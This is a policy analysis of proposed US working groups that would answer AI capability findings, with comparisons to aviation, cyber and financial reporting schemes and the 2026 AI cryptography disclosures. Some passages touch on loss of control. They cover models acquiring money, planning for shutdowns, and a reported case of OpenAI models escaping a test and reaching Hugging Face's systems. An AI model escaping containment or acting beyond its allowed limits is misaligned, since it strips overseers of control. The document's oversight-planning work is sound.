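| Cyberattacks | CISA | Cybersecurity offices of the Energy Department and the Treasury |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration | Homeland Security and State departments; BIS |
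| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA | Federal Election Commission, Federal Trade Commission, an FBI task force on foreign influence, the State Department's Global Engagement Center |
| Autonomy and loss of control | A team inside the coordinator | Treasury offices for cybersecurity and for illicit finance |

Every group would also include the Commerce Department's testing centre, CISA's infrastructure division, the White House science office, the Justice Department, and the National Science Foundation staff who run a shared computing programme for AI researchers.

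The groups would vary greatly in size. The proposal lists 11 bodies for biology, so that group would have 16 members with the five common ones, not counting companies. The cyber list has only three bodies and leaves out the NSA, which now decides which models count as covered frontier models.

CISA would lead two groups and sit on all six. That was ambitious even before the cuts to its staff.

### What a group would do

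A group would first check the finding, so that hospitals or utilities don't spend months preparing for what turns out to be a testing error. It would also write response plans in advance. A plan might specify who asks the developer to restrict a model, who calls the utilities, and what the cloud company should do if the developer can't be reached. Under the proposal, developers would also be asked to write their own plans and rehearse them with the agencies.

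Each group would also work with companies and standards bodies on what a report should contain and which results are serious. This should keep people from using the same rating to mean different things. In the proposal's example, one person might rate a capability as "high" if it could be expected to cause 10 deaths, while another might reserve the word for 1,000. If the chemical group used the first meaning and the cyber group the second, the coordinator would send its most senior people to the wrong problem.

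A group's last task is to find defensive uses for AI. Its members know what defenders lack, so they could tell developers which abilities to test for, such as finding flaws in the ageing software that controls water pumps. Many of these abilities would also help an attacker, so the group would have to share information about them as carefully as it shares warnings.

### A biological case from report to response

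The proposal follows a hypothetical biological case through the system. A developer makes an AI tool for biological design and improves it somewhat with each version. Outside researchers test the newest version before release and conclude that it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon.

If the law requires reports, the researchers tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. Without such a law, the researchers can tell the coordinator themselves if the developer does not. Direct reporting could be important even with a reporting law, because specialised biology tools often fall below the proposed computing threshold.

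The coordinator passes the report to the biological group. HHS and the Defense Department lead this group together in the scenario, although the list of groups gives only HHS as its lead. The lead confirms the finding in a government laboratory. Health agencies then work out what the tool could make possible and adjust the country's defences.

Over the following months, the group monitors the tool and others like it. The group may ask the developer to admit only users who belong to a recognised institution and have a good reason to use the tool. Scientists and officials help DNA firms improve their screening of orders. The government might also require each design to carry a signed certificate recording what the user asked the tool to do, so that a DNA firm could check it before filling the order. HHS's vaccine agency explores whether the tool can speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

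In the proposal's cyber scenario, utilities patch their systems and a later attack fails. The biological scenario has no similar fix, because nobody can patch the human body and a new vaccine may take years. The working group also has limited time, since the scenario assumes that many others could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. If the laboratory work took two months and the DNA firms then needed five more to improve their screening, the better screening would be ready after seven months. That would be five months early if the others took a year to build the tool, but a month late if they took six months.

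Limits on access might not work either. The proposal's summary describes the tool as open-source, so anyone could keep a copy of the older versions, and the developer could hold back only the newest one. The laboratory would also have to avoid creating the danger it was assessing. It might work with harmless substitutes, but that would leave some doubt about the result.

### When no agency owns the threat

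Autonomy is the only area for which the proposal identifies no existing agency that could lead. Treasury offices make sense as members because the proposal's idea of autonomy includes a model that acquires money, and the Treasury has experience tracing money.

The coordinator would therefore lead this group for the time being, as it would for any danger that no one else is responsible for. Homeland Security does something similar for infrastructure by watching for risks that cross sectors. This is a sensible stopgap, but it would leave a small office with less time for reports. If three of the coordinator's 15 staff worked full-time on autonomy, that time would fall from 3,300 working days a year to 2,640.

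The stopgap could also become permanent, because few agencies will volunteer for a difficult, unfunded duty. Congress could limit the coordinator to a year in the role, then require the president to name a lead and request funding.

If a model got loose, the developer would have to respond first, and the cloud company that runs the model could shut it off. The group would mainly help beforehand, by settling who may order a shutdown and making sure that the developer and the cloud company have both practised one.

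### One model, several groups

A new general-purpose model may be better at hacking, biology and persuasion all at once. If the coordinator sends the developer's report to all the relevant groups, several sets of officials might call the same engineers with the same questions.

The working groups might also disagree about who should have a model. The cyber group might want hundreds of utilities to have it so that they can find flaws in their own systems, while the biological group wants almost nobody to have it. The developer could offer the utilities a version that refuses questions about biology, which would satisfy both groups if the safeguard held. If it didn't, somebody would have to choose between the two groups. The council that coordinates infrastructure agencies works by consensus, which would be slow with a launch a few weeks away. It would be better for the coordinator to name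 one agency to handle each model, and for the White House to settle disputes within days.

A harder problem arises when each group sees only a tolerable part of the danger. The cyber group may find that a model is competent at hacking but not exceptional. The autonomy team may find that the same model can work for days without help, but mostly on harmless tasks. A model with both abilities could still overwhelm a utility's security staff by attacking without pause. The testing centre would be best placed to notice this combined risk because it would sit on every group and see the full results, but it would need a bigger budget to do that well.

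The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems would also have concerned two groups, the cyber group because of the break-in and the autonomy group because the models escaped their test. Having two groups would be worse than having one if each waited for the other to call Hugging Face.

### Gains too small to set off an alarm

Suppose a model succeeds at a test attack 10% of the time, and each update raises that rate by four percentage points. A group that raises the alarm only when a single update adds at least 10 points would never do so, even though the model would succeed 42% of the time after eight updates. If the group instead raised the alarm when the success rate reached 30%, it would do so at the fifth update. The members would have to agree on that threshold in advance, but that is easier than noticing a danger that grows in small steps.

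The biological scenario is an example, since each version of the tool improves a little. In the longer 2024 paper, such gains are a reason to have standing groups. A gain of four percentage points won't prompt the president to call a meeting, but a specialist who sees every result can tell when the total gain has become worrying.

Continuous monitoring, which Kraprayoon and colleagues left for later, would also let agencies track improvements developers make to models after training. The groups wouldn't have to adopt it at the same time. The cyber group could start now, while the chemical group kept a simple alarm until its evidence changed.

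### When the White House takes over

The proposal is somewhat unclear about when the president and the National Security Council should take over from a lead agency. The main text puts them in charge of the gravest threats to life, but an appendix to the longer paper only calls for notifying them when hundreds could die. Officials could reasonably combine the two rules by notifying the White House early and leaving the lead agency in charge until the danger is clearer.

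Unlike a working group, the council can order a reluctant agency to act or settle a dispute between two departments. It is less suited to running the technical work. The Trump administration cut the council's staff sharply in May 2025, so it would depend heavily on the groups for expertise.

The proposal also applies its rule for alerting the council inconsistently. CISA alerts the council in the cyber scenario, but nobody does in the biological one, although an engineered virus could kill far more people than a power cut. A list of specific results that always go to the White House would be harder to overlook than a rule based on estimated deaths.

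### The task forces and councils of late 2026

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is the closest thing to the proposed groups. The Commerce Department's testing centre set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security (including CISA), and the National Institutes of Health. More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026.

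The members develop tests, assess risks together and try to make models misbehave. They cover nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers, conventional military uses, and threats to infrastructure. The announcement doesn't name persuasion or autonomy, though its list of subjects is open-ended.

TRAINS therefore does much of a working group's first job, verifying findings. But its members are government agencies, and it has no stated duty to plan a response or warn anyone outside government. Its founding health member was a research institution, not the agency that tells hospitals about outbreaks. In the power-grid example, TRAINS could confirm that the model was dangerous without anyone warning the utilities.

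The White House task force set up in October has no publicly known working groups of this kind. Gold reported that at its first meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them. These resemble the cyber, biological and autonomy groups, and the advisers could recommend a lead agency for each. But health may get less attention than it needs. Scott Kupor told Curi that he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and none of the leaders listed in Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) runs a health agency.

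ANCHOR-CI could supply the outside members that TRAINS lacks. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) describes four types of council that infrastructure operators and their government partners can form under the framework. One type deals with threats to several sectors, and the former CISA employee writing for CyberScoop suggests it could address AI threats. Such a council could receive confirmed findings from TRAINS and decide with utilities how to respond. But CISA's director can approve or remove any member of the sector councils, so companies might hesitate to criticise the agency. The framework is also guaranteed for only two years.

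### Whether to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

Some groups want the government to protect AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called for AI data centres to become the 17th sector, under a better-staffed CISA. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) proposed a wider sector that would also include model developers, chipmakers and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

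CISA has proposed four conditions for creating a new sector: its parts serve a common function, its failure would cause debilitating harm, existing rules are inadequate, and coordination would bring a real benefit. Space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biology) were candidates in 2024, but President Biden added neither. Officials said space was already part of many sectors and the risks in biology weren't distinctive enough.

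The objection to space seems to apply to AI too, since hospitals, banks and utilities all use it. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that other agencies already oversaw space and biology, while none has comparable authority over AI. It adds that AI has unusual weaknesses, such as that model weights can be stolen and that many products depend on a few models. This is fairly convincing for frontier developers but less so for data centres, whose power failures and break-ins are familiar problems.

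The designation wouldn't replace the working groups, however, because it would mainly protect AI companies from attack, while the groups would protect everyone else from what AI models can do. Members of the new sector would have to report cyberattacks under the 2022 law on critical infrastructure. That should cover the theft of a model over a network, but a planned test of a model on a simulated grid isn't a cyberattack, so the developer presumably wouldn't have to report the result.

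Former officials who spoke to Johnson expected AI companies to receive the designation eventually but doubted it would be simple. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk at Homeland Security, predicted a turf war, because everyone in government would have to agree on a lead agency, and the Commerce Department and the Treasury have been more prominent in AI policy than CISA. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, warned against simply adding another sector when the existing 16 are "all over the place" in how they work.

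Hayden also described a quicker route than creating a 17th sector. Under ANCHOR-CI, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors, so OpenAI and Anthropic could join the information technology sector. That would give CISA a regular forum with them, which it lacked when Mythos appeared.

The 2024 decision about the bioeconomy may matter more for the working groups. DNA firms have no sector of their own, so a biological group would have to bring them in separately, whatever the government decides about AI.

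### Which threats still lack an owner

Responsibility is clearest for nuclear weapons, because the National Nuclear Security Administration already tests AI models and knows which answers are dangerous. The response to cyberattacks is split among too many bodies, with CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and the national cyber director each running part of it and none responsible for all of it.

For biological and chemical weapons, the government can test models, but no agency has a clear duty to tell hospitals, laboratories or chemical plants about the results. HHS is the obvious choice for biology. Hersman recommends that officials and developers rehearse a crisis together, which would show whether HHS staff know whom to contact. Homeland Security is a weaker choice for chemicals than it seems, because Congress let its programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse in July 2023, almost a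 year before the proposal named the department as the lead.

The White House task force is handling autonomy by default. It demanded the incident reports and has until February to work out a longer-term answer.

The federal government is less equipped to deal with AI persuasion than it was in 2024. Congress let the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire that December. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and Homeland Security put CISA's disinformation staff on leave. Many Republicans thought that such offices had encouraged social media companies to censor Americans, and they would suspect any new group of the same. The group could avoid some of that suspicion by testing only how well models persuade people, without judging what anyone posts online. The Federal Trade Commission could take on fraud, because it already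 pursues companies that deceive their customers and its chairman helps lead the task force. No agency would yet be clearly responsible for countering foreign governments that use AI to manipulate American voters.

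## What earlier exchanges and recent cases show about whether this works

Naming a lead agency for each threat is worthwhile only if warnings help defenders. No exchange for information about AI capabilities has run long enough to show whether warnings help, and Gold Eagle's value is still unclear. The evidence comes mostly from older exchanges in cybersecurity, aviation, counterterrorism and finance, and from the cryptography findings that AI companies gave the government in 2026.

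Most exchanges measure activity, such as the number of members or reports received. Those figures show that people use the exchange, but a hospital can receive a thousand alerts and still lose its patients' records. A more useful measure is whether anyone acted on a warning, for example by installing a patch. The harm avoided matters most but is the hardest to measure, because an attack that never happens leaves no record.

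The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has pointed out this gap and recommended that the national cyber director set "outcome-oriented performance measures" for sharing cyber threat information, according to JD Supra. One such measure would compare how many utilities made a repair within a month among those that received a warning and similar ones that didn't. Auditors of CISA's main sharing scheme had to rely largely on activity counts and interviews.

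### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing scheme lets participants' computers share technical details of cyberattacks. If a bank's software notices an internet address that attackers are using, it sends the address to CISA, whose system forwards it to the other participants. Their software can then block it.

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited the scheme repeatedly. In 2017 it found that the department had a working process but still had trouble sharing information effectively, according to Security Magazine's *DHS Can Improve Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2017). DHS OIG (2020) reported that the number of participants and the volume of information had both grown. It told CISA to get participants to share more, finish upgrading the system, and hire staff for training and outreach.

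DHS OIG (2022) found much the same pattern for 2019 and 2020. CISA reported over 15% more federal participants and 13% more non-federal participants, but it had made little progress on the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors' finding that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". For example, a hospital that receives only an internet address doesn't know who is using it, whether the attack is still going on, or whether blocking the address would cut off a legitimate supplier.

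The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%, The Record reported. Because participation fell by only 56%, the number of indicators shared per participant fell by about 84% on average. The departure of one large contributor could explain this. CISA partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. The Washington Times (2024) attributed the scheme's troubles to security concerns involving CISA. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supplied the data.

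A later audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA was meeting its legal requirements but hadn't finalised plans for the scheme's future. Inspectors general from seven parts of the government were more positive about the 2015 Act as a whole, judging sharing under it adequate though they also found barriers, according to Mondaq. The findings are compatible because the Act also protects companies that share threat data outside CISA's scheme.

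None of this is good evidence of whether the scheme prevented attacks, but it is more useful for understanding how an exchange can fail. An AI office would have even fewer suppliers of information, perhaps five to ten developers, and if the one with the strongest model stopped reporting, the office could lose most of what it needed to know. Legal protection wouldn't necessarily prevent that, since the 2015 Act was in force throughout the decline from 2020 to 2022. The quality problem should be easier to avoid, because an analyst could read each capability report and call the developer with questions, whereas attack indicators are numerous and go out of date quickly.

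### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021 so that officials and companies could plan for and respond to attacks together. It rests on powers Congress granted in the 2021 defence authorisation act, according to the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). Membership is voluntary, and CISA says the group is not a policy forum.

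The Collaborative had an early test in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a small program built into a vast number of products. Members compared what they were seeing, and CISA published guidance and a list of affected software. But security companies and software makers were also working on the flaw independently, so it's hard to tell how much the Collaborative added.

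By 2024 CISA had asked its outside advisers how to improve the group. CyberMaterial's *Revamping U.S. Cyber Defense Partnerships* (2024) reports that experts complained of unclear membership rules and barriers to taking part. The government's unpublished list of trusted partners for covered frontier models could easily draw the same complaint.

The best evidence that the Collaborative works comes from its warnings about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The criminals often spend hours or days inside a network first, so if a researcher or security company notices them, CISA can call the victim before the data is locked. CISA sent more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023, and said that many of the organisations it warned early that year had removed the intruders before losing data.

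That is closer to a measure of harm avoided than anything in the audits of Automated Indicator Sharing, but it is CISA's own account, and some victims would have found the intruders without help. The warnings were also easier to act on than a capability report usually is, because CISA could name the victim and the intruder was already inside. A utility told only that a model can break into power grids has no known intruder to remove. The working group would first have to turn the finding into a specific task, such as updating a particular control program.

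### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has expertise in aircraft but doesn't license or fine pilots, took over in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

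Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports to NASA. Its analysts read each report, remove details that would identify the sender, and return the part with the sender's name, stamped as proof of filing. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards and put many of the anonymised reports in a public database.

The person who files gets two kinds of protection. The FAA can't use the report to punish them, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will normally waive the penalty if:

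- the person reported to NASA within 10 days;
- the violation was not deliberate and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million, which is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them. The evidence that these reports prevent crashes is weaker. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have also improved, and nobody can say precisely how much of the gain came from the reports.

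Good information doesn't guarantee a response either. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in a little over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

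The NASA system works alongside a strict regulator, although people often cite it as a reason to keep regulators away from AI reporting. Pilots value immunity because the FAA would otherwise penalize them. Federal law doesn't require AI developers to disclose most test results, so a promise not to punish them for reporting offers little beyond protection from measures such as the June export controls. The aviation record therefore fits best with requiring a short list of reports and protecting whatever else companies volunteer.

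Anonymity would do little for the ten or so frontier developers, but it might work for their engineers and testers. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a near miss without her employer's approval, and the body could combine her report with similar ones from other companies. The FAA pays for NASA's reporting system, which suggests that the neutral body needn't have independent funding. The separation that matters to pilots is between the people who read the reports and those who impose penalties.

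### Counterterrorism and financial crime

The National Counterterrorism Center, Hersman's model for an AI fusion centre, opened in 2004 to combine what different agencies knew about terrorists. In November 2009, a Nigerian banker told the US embassy that he was worried about his son's extremism. Intelligence agencies had separate signs that al-Qaeda in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack. On Christmas Day the son tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but the bomb failed and passengers overpowered him. The Senate Intelligence Committee identified 14 points of failure across several agencies and concluded that the centre was not adequately organised for its job.

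That case shows that giving one office access to information doesn't ensure that anyone connects it. It can't show whether the centre has been worthwhile overall, because it is a single case and successes in counterterrorism often stay secret. An AI office would have far fewer reports to search, which should help. It would also depend on companies for much of its information, whereas the counterterrorism centre mostly uses what other agencies collect.

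The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects reports of suspicious transactions, has the opposite problem. Banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. When the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018, the median bank said that investigators had followed up on about 4% of its reports. The reports are more useful than that figure suggests, because investigators also search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, and the banks had an interest in making the burden look pointless. Still, FinCEN, like the CyberTipline, shows that firms report too much when the law punishes them for failing to report but not for over-reporting. An AI office could limit over-reporting by telling each developer which of its reports had been useful. This is practical with ten companies but not with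 thousands of banks.

### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the last weeks of 2026, the government and AI companies had to do much of the proposed office's work themselves. They were handling two separate sets of findings about cryptography, which many people confused with each other.

| | Published lattice results | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Who made them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
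| What they affect | New standards meant to resist quantum computers | Other cryptography now in use |
| Present danger | No practical attack | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |
| What outsiders can check | Four papers with computer-checked proofs | Very little, since the methods and the affected algorithms are secret |
| Official advice | Keep moving to the new standards | Move to the new standards faster |

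#### The published results

On 16 November, Anthropic gave its lattice results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of cryptographers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic also told the US government before publishing. Anthropic published the papers and the panel released its assessment on 30 November.

Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and certain problems about them seem hard even for a quantum computer. The new federal standards ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and ML-DSA, which signs messages, rely on such problems. Their lattices consist of structured blocks of size *n*. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm whose running time, for a fixed number of blocks, grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, much more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

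If an attack took 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it took exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, the number would rise only from 2^64 to 2^81. This simplified calculation leaves out enormous extra factors in the real attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and add security by using more blocks, so the improvement doesn't apply directly to how their security scales.

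The panel recommended continuing the switch to the new standards, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent trying to break them. An AI office could usefully collect such negative results too, since defenders can worry less about a kind of misuse that someone has seriously attempted without success.

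On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results, remained confident in the new standards, and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition.

As a test of early expert review, this went fairly well. The panel had two weeks with the results and gave the public a clear judgement on the day they came out. But according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), rumours spread during those two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used older systems.

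#### The unpublished discoveries

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the other weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say they promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that British officials learned of the discovery from their American partner through classified channels. At least one large internet company, Cloudflare, was also briefed, according to its chief executive.

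The public learned of this on 2 December, when the national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies didn't say which cryptography. The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to the new standards faster. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), eight technology companies backed the effort that day.

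Keeping the details vague may not have hidden much. Within hours, Valsorda inferred from the NSA's list of discouraged methods that the weakness probably affected 256-bit elliptic curves, a type of cryptography common on the web (*What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, 2026). The government hasn't confirmed this, and he may be wrong. But if a cryptographer could work it out that quickly, a foreign intelligence agency could too, while ordinary companies still had to guess what to replace first.

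The warning changed what some defenders were doing. Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. These changes show that defenders acted, but not yet that the warning prevented harm. The warning also had a financial cost, as the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

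#### What a standing office would have changed

A reporting law would probably have changed little, since the companies say they came forward promptly without one. Communication was the weak point. On Monday, Anthropic published an attack on the new standards. On Wednesday, officials urged people to move to those standards quickly for a different reason, without explaining that it was separate from the attack. A bank that had read only Monday's headlines might reasonably have paused its migration.

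The UK's cyber agency cleared up that confusion on Thursday without naming an algorithm, so American officials could presumably have done the same in their warning on Wednesday. A coordinator that knew about both findings could have prepared one explanation, warned the industry's sharing centres in advance, and had someone ready to answer questions. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) describes how the warnings were actually received.

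Deciding who speaks for the government would also have helped. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that NIST should do so, because many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and that outside experts should receive briefings they are free to discuss. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards, but it spoke a day late and, as Soghoian notes, didn't seem to address the unpublished discoveries. His proposal would make official reassurance easier to believe, but it wouldn't settle how much detail to release, since experts who can discuss a briefing freely may reveal where the weakness lies.

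An office could not have made the repairs much faster. Replacing cryptography takes years in most organisations, and the British timetable still gives them until the end of 2030 to upgrade their highest-priority systems. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had paused its cryptography research in October at the NSA's request, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If the discovery came by October, a Chinese developer could in principle repeat it by January 2027, before even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own systems.

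The pause could also make companies less willing to report. According to the same sources, Google and OpenAI stopped work too, and the NSA is considering a rule that would let it see any significant finding first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Soghoian replied that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics, and one source complained that leading American companies had stopped work just when defenders needed to know what else was weak. A coordinator outside the NSA might have argued for continuing the defensive research, but it would have needed the White House's support to succeed.

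Cryptography is an unusually easy case for such an office. Replacement standards already existed, the field had experts who could judge a result within two weeks, and the weakness was a fixed mathematical fact. A developer that found its model had a dangerous ability in biology would have no ready-made substitute to recommend. In the long run, the models' ability to find weaknesses also matters more than the weaknesses they have found, and new standards may not withstand that ability forever.

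In this case, tracking the use of ML-KEM would be a better measure than counting reports. ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network. If that share and the equivalent figures for banks and hospitals rose faster after 2 December than before, officials would have reasonable evidence that the warning had made people safer. They could strengthen that evidence by comparing organisations that were briefed directly with similar ones that learned about the problem from the news.
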